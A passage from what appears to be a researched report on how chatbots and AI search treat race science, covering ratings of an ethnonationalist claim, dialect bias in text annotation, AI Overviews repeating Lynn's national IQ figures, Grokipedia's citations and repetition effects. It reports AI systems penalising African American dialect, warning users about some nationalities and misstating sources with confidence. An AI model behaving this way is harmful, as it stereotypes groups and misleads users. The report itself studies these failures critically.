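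None of these studies repeats Omiye's nine questions, so they don't show whether current chatbots still recommend the old kidney equation. Newer models don't always give better answers. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, later models gave unacceptable answers to 21.5% of the prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered acceptably, counting faults of every kind.

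### Rating an ethnonationalist claim

Diaz-Papkovich, Kuntzleman and colleagues (2026) found in *From Wikipedia to AI* that three popular chatbots also commonly mentioned genetics outside medicine, in answers about nationalities. It therefore matters how chatbots handle bad genetic arguments, though mentioning genetics isn't an error in itself.

Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, tested one such argument after seeing Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, recommend Frank Salter as a reference. Salter is a former Max Planck biologist whose book *On Genetic Interests* is popular on the far right. Scarso and colleagues wrote a statement in Salter's style. It begins with kin selection, the well-supported idea that evolution can favour helping close relatives because they share one's genes. It then extends this idea to whole populations with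 common ancestry and concludes that migration and mixing create evolutionary pressure to keep populations distinct.

Scarso and colleagues reject the extension because ethnic groups are too genetically varied to work like families. The statement is not about intelligence and doesn't rank groups, so the results are only indirect evidence about how chatbots handle claims on race and IQ.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked more than 25 versions of Claude, Grok, GPT and Gemini to rate the statement from 0 (completely unreliable) to 100 (fully supported by scientific consensus). They told the models to ignore political and moral considerations and to output only a number. They also used two control statements to check that the models knew basic biology. The first was a correct description of natural selection, which every model rated between 95 and 100 on average. The second was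 the false claim that parents who build muscle through exercise have children born with stronger muscles, and its average ratings were between 0 and 5.

The scores for the ethnonationalist statement varied much more. These averages come from tests in November 2025 through the API, the interface that programmers use:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.8 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.0 |
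| Grok 4 Fast with reasoning | 54.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning | 50.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.9 |
| Grok 3 | 30.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 25.0 |
| Grok 4 | 24.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 |

Scarso and colleagues describe the Fast scores as two to five times higher than those of all other models. That slightly overstates the gap, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 45, but the Fast versions still clearly stand out. They matter because they supply the default answers on X. Other versions of Grok scored about the same as competitors' models, so the company's politics can't fully explain the high scores.

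### Scores that changed without notice

In late October 2025, Grok 4's ratings on the web ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75, while the API score was still about 25. Scarso and colleagues found no official announcement, only a post Elon Musk had shared about an update to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. The website may also have begun sending questions to a Fast version, since the new web average of 71 is close to Grok 4 Fast's 70.

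By February 2026 the order of the two interfaces' scores had reversed. Grok 4.1 Fast still averaged 75 through the API, but on the web it returned 0 in 13 of 15 runs and 40 and 42 in the other two. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a breakdown rather than a judgment, partly because one response contained both 40 and 0. Gemini 3 Pro showed the opposite gap, scoring 15 through the API and about 36 on the web. GPT-5.2 scored about 20 on both. Most researchers test the API because it is easier to automate, so their results may not describe what the public sees.

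Two models sometimes refused to give a number. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 web runs, on the grounds that a score would lend the statement scientific credibility, but gave a score of 25 in every API run. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 API runs in November and 3 of 20 in February. Their successors, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Chat, never refused. Scarso and colleagues call this an erosion, which is a fair description for GPT, whose average score also rose from about 17 to 24.5. It is less convincing for Claude, because Opus 4.6 gave the statement a score of only 15.

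### How much the ratings show

A single statement in a single wording is a narrow test. The API runs add less evidence than their number suggests, because Scarso and colleagues used the setting that makes answers least random. When a model returns 25 in all 20 runs, the result is closer to one observation than to 20. Using 20 different wordings would have been more informative. The web tests used few runs, and companies have since replaced many of these models.

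Asking for only a number is a bigger problem. Suppose a model gives the opening about kin selection 100 and the conclusion about migration 0. If it averages the two, it answers 50, but if it judges the statement by its weakest part, it answers 0. Both answers could come from the same correct understanding of the biology. Scarso and colleagues didn't ask biologists to rate the statement, so nobody can say whether 15 is a better answer than 35. A score of 75 is much harder to defend, because it presents an unsupported conclusion as mostly reliable.

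Answer formats can distort results elsewhere. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) re-examined a finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. They attribute the failures to the original test's format, which forced the model to choose A, B, C or D and stopped it from asking questions. Scarso and colleagues defend the number as a deliberate test of whether a model can weigh conflicting considerations. The study is good evidence that answers differ between versions and interfaces, but weak evidence of what a chatbot would tell someone who asked about Salter in ordinary words.

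### Names and dialect

A model can reject racist statements and still treat people differently in tasks where nobody asks about race. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, looked for such differences in text annotation, the labelling of texts by qualities such as professionalism or anger. Researchers, moderators and employers increasingly use language models for this.

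Törnberg collected more than 4 million judgments from 19 models. In the first experiment, each model read short introductions, such as one from someone who enjoys quiet moments at home, and answered yes-or-no questions about the person. The introductions came in pairs that were identical except for the name, which was typical of White Americans in one and of a minority group in the other. In the second experiment, the names did not indicate the person's group, and each text appeared in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar.

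The gap is the share of "yes" answers for the minority version minus the share for the other version, in percentage points:

| Judgment | Black names compared with White names | African American dialect compared with standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |

Names made little difference. Across all groups and questions, only 116 of 2,964 tests were significant after correction. Many of the small gaps matched stereotypes, such as more "yes" answers on intelligence for Asian names and fewer on confidence. Törnberg stresses how many models showed the same gap. For example, 18 of 19 rated people with Black names as more aggressive. But the models learned from similar web pages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 18 independent results would be, and the average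 gap was only 1.2 points.

The choice of names adds some doubt. Törnberg selected them partly by a language model's measure of similarity, which put Arlene and Rajesh on the Arab list. The Black women's list includes Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which suggest an older person, so some of the gaps may reflect age rather than race.

The dialect gaps are far too large to dismiss in this way, but some of the gap in professional tone may be a response to informality. Many people would also call standard English more professional, and Törnberg didn't test an informal dialect associated with White speakers. Informality can't excuse judgments about crime, however. Llama 4 Maverick never linked the standard English texts with prison, but did so for 22% of the versions in African American dialect. The experiment used only 35 pairs of texts, so the exact percentages could change with other examples.

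On hiring, all 19 models favoured Black and Arab names in one experiment but penalised African American dialect in the other. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models not to discriminate by name, because that is the best-known test, and have overcorrected. He has no access to the companies' training data, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one. An employer who checked a hiring system only by swapping names would conclude that it favoured Black applicants and miss the much larger penalty for dialect.

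### Refusing, rating or explaining

Scarso and colleagues consider refusal the most defensible response they saw. They argue that giving any number puts a pseudo-scientific claim on the same scale as established science. Numbers are also easy to repeat without their context, as the spread of Sierra Leone's 45.07 shows. But refusing doesn't tell the reader what is wrong with the claim, and someone who already suspects a cover-up may take it as confirmation. In medicine, refusing could do harm, because a Black patient with an old test result needs to know that the equation has changed.

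Ratings are quick to read and can express degrees of doubt, and researchers can compare them across dozens of models. They work reasonably well for a simple factual statement, such as the one about inherited muscles, but badly for arguments like Salter's, where readers need to know which step fails.

A chatbot that explains its answer can accept the sound part of an argument and reject the rest. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* reports how Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google, answered Omiye's nine questions. The model's answers on lung capacity, brain size and the genetic basis of race rejected the false premises, and health equity specialists agreed that those answers were free of bias. But longer answers leave more room for mistakes. In one 2023 answer, Claude called race a social construct without biological validity, then attributed it to "subtle genetic influences".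 Bard reported no racial difference in pain thresholds but added unsupported claims about Black patients' culture.

A chatbot's best default is still to explain its answer, because a reader can check reasons but not a bare number or a refusal. Even the refusals that Scarso and colleagues admire were useful mainly because they included reasons. If someone asks for Sierra Leone's average IQ, a good answer would explain where the widely copied figure comes from and why it is unreliable.

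## What happens when AI search looks up a group difference?

In 2024 Patrik Hermansson, a Hope Not Hate researcher investigating the revival of race science, typed "Pakistan IQ" into Google. An AI Overview, a summary that Google's language model writes from web pages, appeared above the usual links and gave the answer as 80. Searches for "Sierra Leone IQ" and "Kenya IQ" produced 45.07 and 75.2. According to Mind Matters' *Why Google Search does not sum up the world’s knowledge*, Hermansson immediately recognised Lynn's figures because he was trying to debunk the work they came from.

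Most people who search for a country's IQ would not recognise the flaws in the figure they find. Sierra Leone's figure of 45.07 looks carefully measured because it has two decimal places, but even a random sample of 119 Sierra Leoneans would leave a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way.

Journalists at Wired confirmed Hermansson's results and found that answers from Copilot and Perplexity also drew on Lynn's work. People of Color in Tech's *Google, Microsoft, Perplexity AI Search Results Promote Debunked Racist Research* (2024) reports that Google and Microsoft both pointed to the scarcity of good pages and said their summaries include links for anyone who wants to look further.

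The web probably does have few good sources on national IQs. When Mind Matters searched for the IQs of Pakistan and Sierra Leone in Freespoke, a lesser-known search engine, none of the links led to an academic source. A search for "Canada IQ" produced three results about an "investor quotient", then a racist diatribe and, further down, a world ranking whose notes mentioned Lynn. A reader can tell from such a list that the web has little to offer on the question, whereas an AI Overview can reduce the same material to a single number and state it confidently.

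The links are a weaker defence. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam write in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* that users are now likely to stop reading the results page after the AI-generated text. Google also doesn't have to write a summary when material is scarce, since it could show only the links.

Rebecca Sear told Wired that promoting these figures helps the race science movement and could radicalise users. The geneticist Adam Rutherford also blamed scientists who had cited Lynn uncritically for years. His criticism is fair, because a search system that favoured academic work over quiz sites would still find many papers that use Lynn's numbers.

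### How such queries fare now

Nobody seems to have published a systematic retest of these searches since 2024, so it is unclear how often AI search still gives Lynn's figures. Broader tests suggest that this depends on the product. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and researchers from NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, wrote 30 questions based on false stories promoted by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but some search engines' summaries warranted more caution. These questions may be an easier test than national IQs, because fact-checkers often publish direct rebuttals of false news stories.

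Google's AI Overviews are common. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025. An AI Overview appeared for 51.5% of the queries that best represented real searches. One set of factual questions produced a summary 86.2% of the time, but only 76.5% when the researchers reduced the same questions to keywords. "What is the average IQ in Sierra Leone?" is therefore probably more likely to trigger a summary than "Sierra Leone IQ".

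Summaries were even more common for political queries, at 93.8%. Across the sensitive queries they tested, Grossman and colleagues found that AI search relied on less credible sources than traditional search. A third of the AI Overviews took a stance, compared with 5.6% of the answers from Google's Gemini model. Those figures cover many subjects, so they don't show what Google's summaries contain about race.

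### From a query to a number

An AI search system starts by looking for pages that match the query. For national IQs, most of these pages have the same origin. Warne wrote in August 2026 that nearly every online table of average IQ by country goes back to the dataset that Lynn and Vanhanen began. New copies still appear, such as Quizvo's *Average IQ by Country* (2026), an article on a quiz website that ranks Japan and Taiwan first at 106.5 and credits Lynn, Vanhanen and Becker.

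The system then has to choose among the candidates. Many search systems convert the query and each passage of text into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They can then compare the two lists:

similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the query's list and p is the passage's. The formula multiplies corresponding entries, adds the results, and divides by the lengths of the two lists. A result near 1 means that the texts are about much the same thing, not that the passage is true. A table row containing "Sierra Leone" and "average IQ" is likely to match the query better than a long article about why nobody has a representative sample from Sierra Leone.

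Google also uses other signals and doesn't publish exactly how it weighs them. But Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini were less likely than ordinary Google search to draw on popular, university or government websites. They were also less likely to use sites that block Google's AI crawler, the program that collects pages for its AI products, even though AI Overviews could still access those sites. Reputable publishers often restrict such crawlers, so AI answers could leave out some of the best criticism of a bad number.

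AI search may also link to a copy instead of the original. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* found that the tools cited syndicated and copied versions of news articles. A copied IQ figure is a poor substitute for Becker's spreadsheet, which has notes on each sample.

Finally, a language model writes an answer from the passages and can leave out a caveat. Quizvo advises readers to interpret its figures cautiously and says they don't measure fixed biological intelligence. These caveats come before the table, so a model that uses only one row will leave them out. Google's summaries similarly gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity, and Google removed the summaries from some searches after a Guardian investigation, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical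 searches after Guardian investigation* (2026).

Models can also fail to signal when their own answers are uncertain. Fortune (2025) reports that in the Columbia test, ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 news articles but signalled uncertainty only 15 times and never declined to answer. Copilot was the exception, declining more questions than it answered. Companies have since replaced these models, but Common Sense Media found a similar problem in a newer test of more than 2,600 searches, using accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports that Google's AI features gave right and wrong answers with similar confidence and treated forum posts as comparable to peer-reviewed research.

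*Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe* (McNeal, 2026) quotes Google's reply that the queries were ambiguous, contrived and unlike real searches. That is a fair objection to using the test to estimate how often children see bad answers, but it is less relevant to "Pakistan IQ", which is the sort of query a curious person would type.

Other research suggests that the supply of sources matters. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that reasoning barely improved models' fact-checking and that web search gave mixed results. Giving the models direct access to high-quality evidence helped far more. For national IQs, someone would first have to write that evidence in a form that matches the query. Until then, anyone can publish pages that chatbots may draw on instead. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain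 showed that misleading web pages can influence AI Overviews and other chatbots, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*.

### The children's genetic data

AI systems can also send readers to the contested research itself. In a New York Times investigation, McIntire found that ChatGPT and Grok had cited papers based on American children's genetic data, which Pesta had obtained by misleading the NIH.

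Geneticists have published plenty on why such papers can't separate genes from environment, but their criticism may match a query less well than the papers do. Someone who asks whether ancestry predicts intelligence uses almost the same words as the title "Global Ancestry and Cognitive Ability", while a critic is more likely to write about population structure or missing data on family income. The paper also appeared almost two years before the NIH ruled against Pesta, so a system that retrieves only the paper will miss the ruling.

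A chatbot can cite the paper without endorsing it. For example, it could explain why the paper doesn't establish a genetic cause, which would help a reader who had already seen it online. To know how much harm these citations do, researchers would need to read the full answers and compare them with the questions.

### White doctors and "I'm alone with an African"

AI search can treat groups differently without citing any statistic. In July 2026 people complained that Google's summaries differed in style depending on whether someone asked if it was acceptable to want only a White doctor or only a Black one. Google blamed the websites it had drawn on, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026), though Google decides whether to combine those pages into an answer. Its explanation is plausible, because much has been written about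 the possible benefits of Black doctors for Black patients, some of it relying on the newborn study whose main finding now looks discredited. A system that answers each question from a separate set of pages may not apply the same standard to both.

A more serious case followed in August, when a Reddit user noticed that AI Overviews gave safety warnings in response to searches about being alone with members of certain groups. Tangermann and Christian (2026) tried such searches for the technology site Futurism in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*. "I'm alone with an African" produced advice to lock the door and call the emergency services if the user felt unsafe, and a search about an Indian produced a similar warning. According to Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026), the same search about a Briton produced suggestions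 to offer tea and remark on the weather.

Screenshots on social media are weak evidence, because people mostly share the striking ones and they are easy to fake. But others got similar results. Mitra (2026), who researches information retrieval, the science behind search engines, reproduced a harmful answer about Muslims in *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query* and found nothing comparable for Christians or Hindus. Hajdari (2026), writing for Euronews in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, reported the same pattern, with answers that suggested conversation for a Norwegian and the police for a Somali.

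The size of the bias is harder to establish. Mitra notes that answers can vary with the time, place and user, that Google may choose among possible answers partly at random, and that other people saw harmful answers about other religions. If a warning appeared in 30% of searches regardless of the group named, someone who searched once for each of two groups would have a 42% chance of seeing a warning for only one of them (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Many alarming pairs of screenshots would therefore appear by chance, even without any bias in how often warnings are shown.

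But the bias looks real, because the reports mostly go in one direction. If chance were the whole explanation, Britons and Norwegians should have attracted about as many warnings as Africans and Somalis. Measuring the bias would have required repeating each search many times from the same place before Google changed the answers.

Google told Futurism that the results "aren't what they should be", that the inconsistent warnings affected more than one group, and that the word "alone" had played a part. That word may explain why a safety warning appeared, but not why the warning depended on nationality. Fraga (2026) reported in *Google corrige busca com IA após respostas associarem muçulmanos e nacionalidades* that Google had corrected the answers by 24 August.

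This advice may have a different cause from the IQ answers. A model could advise calling the police about a Somali even if no web page does, by combining general safety tips with associations from its training corpus. A reader can trace the IQ figure of 45.07 to a sample from 1966, but the advice implies that Somalis are dangerous without offering any evidence to examine, so it is harder to check.

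### Grokipedia's sources

Some people think a different encyclopedia would fix biased answers. Elon Musk, who has called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda", launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025. His company xAI produces the articles with Grok, and there were 885,279 at launch.

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 99.8% of Grokipedia's articles within three days and compared them with the Wikipedia articles of the same title. They split the text into short overlapping pieces and measured how similar the pieces' embeddings were. The 56% of Grokipedia articles with a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia had an average similarity of 0.90. The rest averaged 0.77, although some also contained text identical to Wikipedia's.

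They then checked the citations against a list on which Wikipedia's volunteer editors rate 880 websites that they often argue about:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
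| The same, leaving out articles marked as adapted from Wikipedia | 0.9% | 11.7% |

Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and VDARE 107 times. Indicator, a publication that Mantzarlis writes for, reported that in all, 2.6 million of Grokipedia's citations (6.0%) went to websites that Wikipedia's editors rate as unreliable, blacklisted or deprecated. That is twice Wikipedia's share.

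The ninefold rise in articles citing a blacklisted source overstates how much worse Grokipedia's sources are than Wikipedia's. Grokipedia has about twice as many citations, so more of its articles would include a blacklisted source even if the mix of sources were the same. By Triedman and Mantzarlis's unrounded figures, the blacklisted share of citations was 3.75 times Wikipedia's, which is still a real decline in quality. Doubling that to account for the extra citations gives 7.5, which accounts for most of the ninefold rise.

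Triedman and Mantzarlis don't give separate figures for the article on race and intelligence. Their closest figures cover 2,056 articles on subjects that Wikipedia classes as controversial. Among these, 21.7% of Grokipedia's articles cited a blacklisted source and 85.5% cited a generally unreliable one. They also differed more from Wikipedia's versions than other articles did, with an average similarity of 0.73. An article in this group could still be accurate, since a single bad citation may support a minor detail.

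### The case against Wikipedia's rules

Musk's supporters can object that this test assumes, without showing, that Wikipedia's editors are unbiased. If the editors are biased, an encyclopedia that sets out to correct them will score badly on their list. Tucker Carlson advertised a 2025 interview with a co-founder of Wikipedia as an exposé of topics including "Banning Conservatives". Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, part of the organisation behind Wikipedia, though he says he did this research independently.

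Triedman and Mantzarlis partly answer the objection by using a second set of ratings, which other researchers compiled from several expert assessments of news sites. On those ratings, 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations went to higher-quality sites, compared with 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Sites with very low scores made up only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times Wikipedia's share. The experts may share some of the editors' political views, so this check is not fully independent. But someone who rejects Wikipedia's judgment of conservative newspapers can still see that Stormfront is a poor source.

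Grokipedia's defenders have a better argument about its sources. Wikipedia prefers secondary sources, which report on or interpret original research, and 40 of its 100 most cited websites are mainstream media outlets, compared with 29 of Grokipedia's. Academic sites make up 19 of Grokipedia's top 100 and only two of Wikipedia's. Someone who distrusts journalists could reasonably prefer an encyclopedia that cites the studies directly.

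For group differences, though, going straight to the studies can make matters worse. Pesta's paper and the papers that use Lynn's table are all academic sources. Readers can't identify them from a website's rating either, because a respected publisher's site may host both sound and discredited papers. Readers need an account of how specialists have judged the evidence, which a good secondary source provides.

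### Other chatbots cite Grokipedia

Grokipedia soon began to appear in other companies' AI answers. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, an extract from The Verge, reports a test of 13.6 million prompts by the search-marketing company Ahrefs. ChatGPT referred to Grokipedia in its answers to more than 263,000 of them, or about 1.9%, compared with about 21% for English Wikipedia. Google's AI products, Perplexity and Microsoft had also started citing Grokipedia.

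Most of the queries were not sensitive. Jim Yu, who runs the search-analysis firm BrightEdge, told The Verge that ChatGPT and AI Overviews used Grokipedia mainly for definitions and encyclopedic facts. AI Overviews usually cited it alongside several other sources, while ChatGPT often listed it among the first. These figures do not show that either system relied on Grokipedia for claims about race and IQ.

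Grokipedia's visibility then fell sharply. Stan Ventures' *The Rise and Fall of Grokipedia*, a marketing firm's reading of Ahrefs data, estimates that search brought it 1.16 million visits in February 2026 and fewer than 210,000 by April. Mentions of Grokipedia in AI Overviews dropped from about 1,000 a day on 10 January to 132 a day on 1 April. ChatGPT's mentions of it fell from 26 a day to none by the end of February.

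These figures are rough. The firm dates the first citations in AI Overviews to 3 October 2025, more than three weeks before Grokipedia existed. At 26 mentions a day, ChatGPT would have needed almost 28 years to produce the 263,000 answers that The Verge reported, so the two counts must measure different things. The fall in search traffic is still large enough to be believable. The firm attributes it to a Google penalty, but that is a guess, and its data end in April.

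### How the circle closes

Grokipedia also cites conversations that people had with Grok and shared publicly. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 such citations. In one of the conversations, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. The answer included a claim about a food contamination scandal and ended with a remark that some of the dirt was speculative. Grokipedia's article on him repeats the claim near the beginning and cites the conversation.

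Triedman and Mantzarlis call this "auto-citogenesis". The word comes from "citogenesis", a joke name for what happens when someone adds an invented fact to Wikipedia, a journalist copies it, and an editor cites the journalist as proof. A chatbot can take part at every stage. Suppose Grok gives a user 45.07 for Sierra Leone and the user shares the conversation. Grokipedia could cite the conversation, ChatGPT could cite Grokipedia, and a blogger could cite ChatGPT. The figure would then have four more sources without any new data, and the next version of Grok might learn it from the blog.

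Grokipedia has cited conversations with Grok, and ChatGPT has cited Grokipedia. Grok conversations are a tiny share of Grokipedia's citations, though, and nobody has shown a national IQ figure passing from Grok to ChatGPT this way.

### Agreement between assistants

Someone who doubted Google's 45.07 in 2024 might have asked Copilot and Perplexity as well. As with the papers that share Lynn's table, agreement would have added almost nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows why:

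new odds = old odds × (chance of these answers if the figure is right ÷ chance of these answers if it is wrong)

If three AI assistants copy one table, they are equally likely to give 45.07 whether the table is right or wrong, so their agreement doesn't change the odds that the figure is right. Suppose instead that three research teams had each tested a new, representative sample, and that each team had a 50% chance of getting close to 45 if the figure was right and a 5% chance if it was wrong. Each matching result would multiply the odds by 10, so three would multiply them by 1,000.

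Two AI assistants can cite different pages and still depend on the same source. Grossman and colleagues measured the overlap between Google's systems by counting the pages that two answers shared and dividing by the total number of different pages they cited. The average for AI Overviews and Gemini was only 0.11. At that level, two answers with ten sources each would share about two. But if all eighteen pages were copies of Lynn's table, both answers would still depend entirely on Lynn. Asking the same system again is no better as a check, even though Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews often changed their sources between two runs of the same query.

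Agreement between assistants is stronger evidence when they can draw on separate studies, such as those on whether a common drug lowers blood pressure, which many research teams have tested on different patients. Disagreement can be useful even when the sources are poor. If three assistants gave 45, 69 and 91 for Sierra Leone, as different websites do, the user would at least know to distrust all three. When the assistants agree, the user can find out whether the number is reliable only by tracing it back to the people who took the test.

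## How do readers and public figures come to believe and use these claims?

A person who sees a claimed average IQ of 45.07 for Sierra Leone in a search summary, then in an online quiz and a chatbot's answer, may well find it more believable each time, even though the repetition adds no evidence. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and they have tested it mostly on trivia.

### Repetition

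In a typical experiment on the illusory truth effect, people read a list of statements and later rate the truth of a second list that mixes those statements with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. People rated repeated statements truer than new ones, by an estimated 0.37 standard deviations after a correction for signs of publication bias (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

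Repetition makes statements seem slightly truer, and the effect can last. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, analysed truth ratings from 567 people and found the effect immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month. Repeated statements had an average rating of 4.52, compared with 4.14 for new ones. The study was a registered report, so publication bias can't explain the result. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that more repetitions produced higher truth ratings.

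Knowing that a claim is false doesn't fully protect people from the effect of repetition. *That's just like, your opinion, man* cites an experiment by Fazio and colleagues in which repetition raised truth ratings even for statements that people knew to be wrong. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports a similar result on a political subject. The higher ratings in both cases don't mean that people changed their minds.

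The test closest to this report's subject used claims about real groups. Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues had ChatGPT list flattering stereotypes, such as that Italians are family-oriented, for *True and Moral by Repetition* (2024). They showed 20 of these to each of 60 Americans for two seconds apiece. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants then rated the truth of these stereotypes at 4.14 on average, compared with 3.93 for stereotypes they hadn't just seen. In a second experiment, with 90 people and a 100-point scale, the averages were 65.6 and 63.2. Another 90 people rated how wrong it would be to apply each stereotype to a new member of the group, and repetition lowered the average rating from 44.2 to 42.1.

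The shifts were small and followed a single extra exposure, and people probably already knew most of the stereotypes. The first experiment may also exaggerate the effect, because the researchers had planned to stop at 60 people if the result was significant by then. None of these experiments used insulting claims or national IQ figures. Ye and colleagues note that repetition doesn't reliably raise belief in extremely implausible statements, so repeating the figure 45.07 might do little to convince readers who understand the IQ scale.

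What people do when they first see a statement also matters:

| First exposure | Average effect of repetition (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Passive reading or listening | 0.47 |
| Unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statement is | 0.42 |
| Judging whether the statement is true | 0.10 |
| Seeing some sign that the statement is false | −0.18 |

These averages come from different sets of studies, so other differences between them may explain part of the pattern. Still, the pattern suggests that repetition makes a statistic more believable most when people read it without asking whether it is true, as someone skimming a search summary might.

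### Citations and precise numbers

AI search also adds citations, which can make an answer look better supported. In Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), 4,927 American adults rated answers that Google's AI Overviews had given to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding references raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Highlighting the passages where the AI was uncertain lowered trust by 0.157 points.

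Li and Aral found that people trusted an answer about as much when one of its links was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Their conclusion that references build trust even when they are invalid is a little too strong, because they replaced only one link per answer. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted answers with one or five citations more than answers with none, but trusted random citations less than valid ones. Readers may overlook one bad link and still notice when the citations have nothing to do with the answer.

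Only one of Li and Aral's questions, whether immigration takes jobs from Americans or creates them, was about a group of people. References had no significant effect on trust in the answer to that question.

*Search Arena* (2025) studied which AI search answers users preferred. Irrelevant citations predicted a preference for an answer almost as strongly as supporting citations did (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). These are correlations, so the preferred answers may have been better in other ways.

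Checking the link would not help much with a national IQ figure, because a link to a table of average IQs would work, be relevant and contain the number.

Precise numbers may add to the effect. *When do you trust AI?* (Kim, Giroux and Lee, 2021) reports five marketing studies in which consumers responded better to information from an AI when its numbers were precise. It is reasonable to expect the two decimal places in 45.07 to have a similar effect, but nobody seems to have tested this.

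The amount of information matters too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. When the researchers limited how much the AI could write, its advantage over human experts disappeared. A chatbot that produced a dozen statistics on race and IQ might therefore persuade people even if several of them were wrong.

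### When a summary changes the finding

A summary can also misstate the research it cites. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) describe a case in which Google told users that women who had an abortion were four times as likely to develop an infection. The study it referred to had found the higher risk in women who decided against an abortion. They also describe a 2025 audit, checked by clinicians, in which the sources cited by a leading AI system did not support about 30% of its individual claims.

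Few readers would catch such a mistake. According to a Pew analysis that Aral and colleagues cite, people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits where an AI summary appeared, compared with 15% where none did.

The evidence that exaggerated summaries change decisions comes from research on shopping. TUN's *Chatbot Bias Can Sway What You Buy, UC San Diego Study Finds* reports that people were 32% more likely to say they would buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. The summaries often made the reviews sound more positive. A summary of a genetics paper could similarly present a link between ancestry and test scores as causal, but none of these studies tested that.

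### Genetics papers on extremist forums

Some readers look for research that supports what they already believe. In *Quantifying and contextualizing the impact of bioRxiv preprints*, Carlson and Harris studied the Twitter audiences of 1,800 biology preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before a journal accepts them. They inferred each user's community from the words in the profiles of that user's followers. Academics made up most of the audience for 95.9% of the preprints.

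White nationalist communities made up 0.24% of the total audience, but about 1.5% of the audiences for genetics and for animal behaviour. They appeared in the audiences of 70 preprints, where their median share was 7.2% and the highest was 25%. The method can misclassify people, since a scientist who argues with white nationalists may attract some of them as followers. Even so, the results suggest that white nationalists concentrate on a few papers and ignore most of biology.

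In May 2022 a white supremacist killed ten people, most of them Black, at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He had posted a 180-page document that cited dozens of scientific studies. *Spread This Like Wildfire!* (Carlson, 2022) traced one of the citations to a 2018 paper in *Nature Genetics* that had searched the DNA of 1.1 million people of European descent for variants associated with years of schooling.

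The document contained an image of a table that anonymous users of the forum 4chan had made within about six weeks of the paper's publication. The document didn't reproduce anything from the paper itself. To make the table, one user took the variants with the strongest links to schooling, looked up how common each was in European and African populations, and kept those with the largest differences. Another user turned the result into a picture. Carlson counted more than 5,100 posts of the table's various versions on 4chan alone.

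This method can produce a striking table whatever the truth is. Some of the hundreds of variants will be more common in Europeans and others in Africans, so selecting among them can make either population look favoured. The table also relies on effects measured in Europeans holding for Africans, which is a known weakness of polygenic scores.

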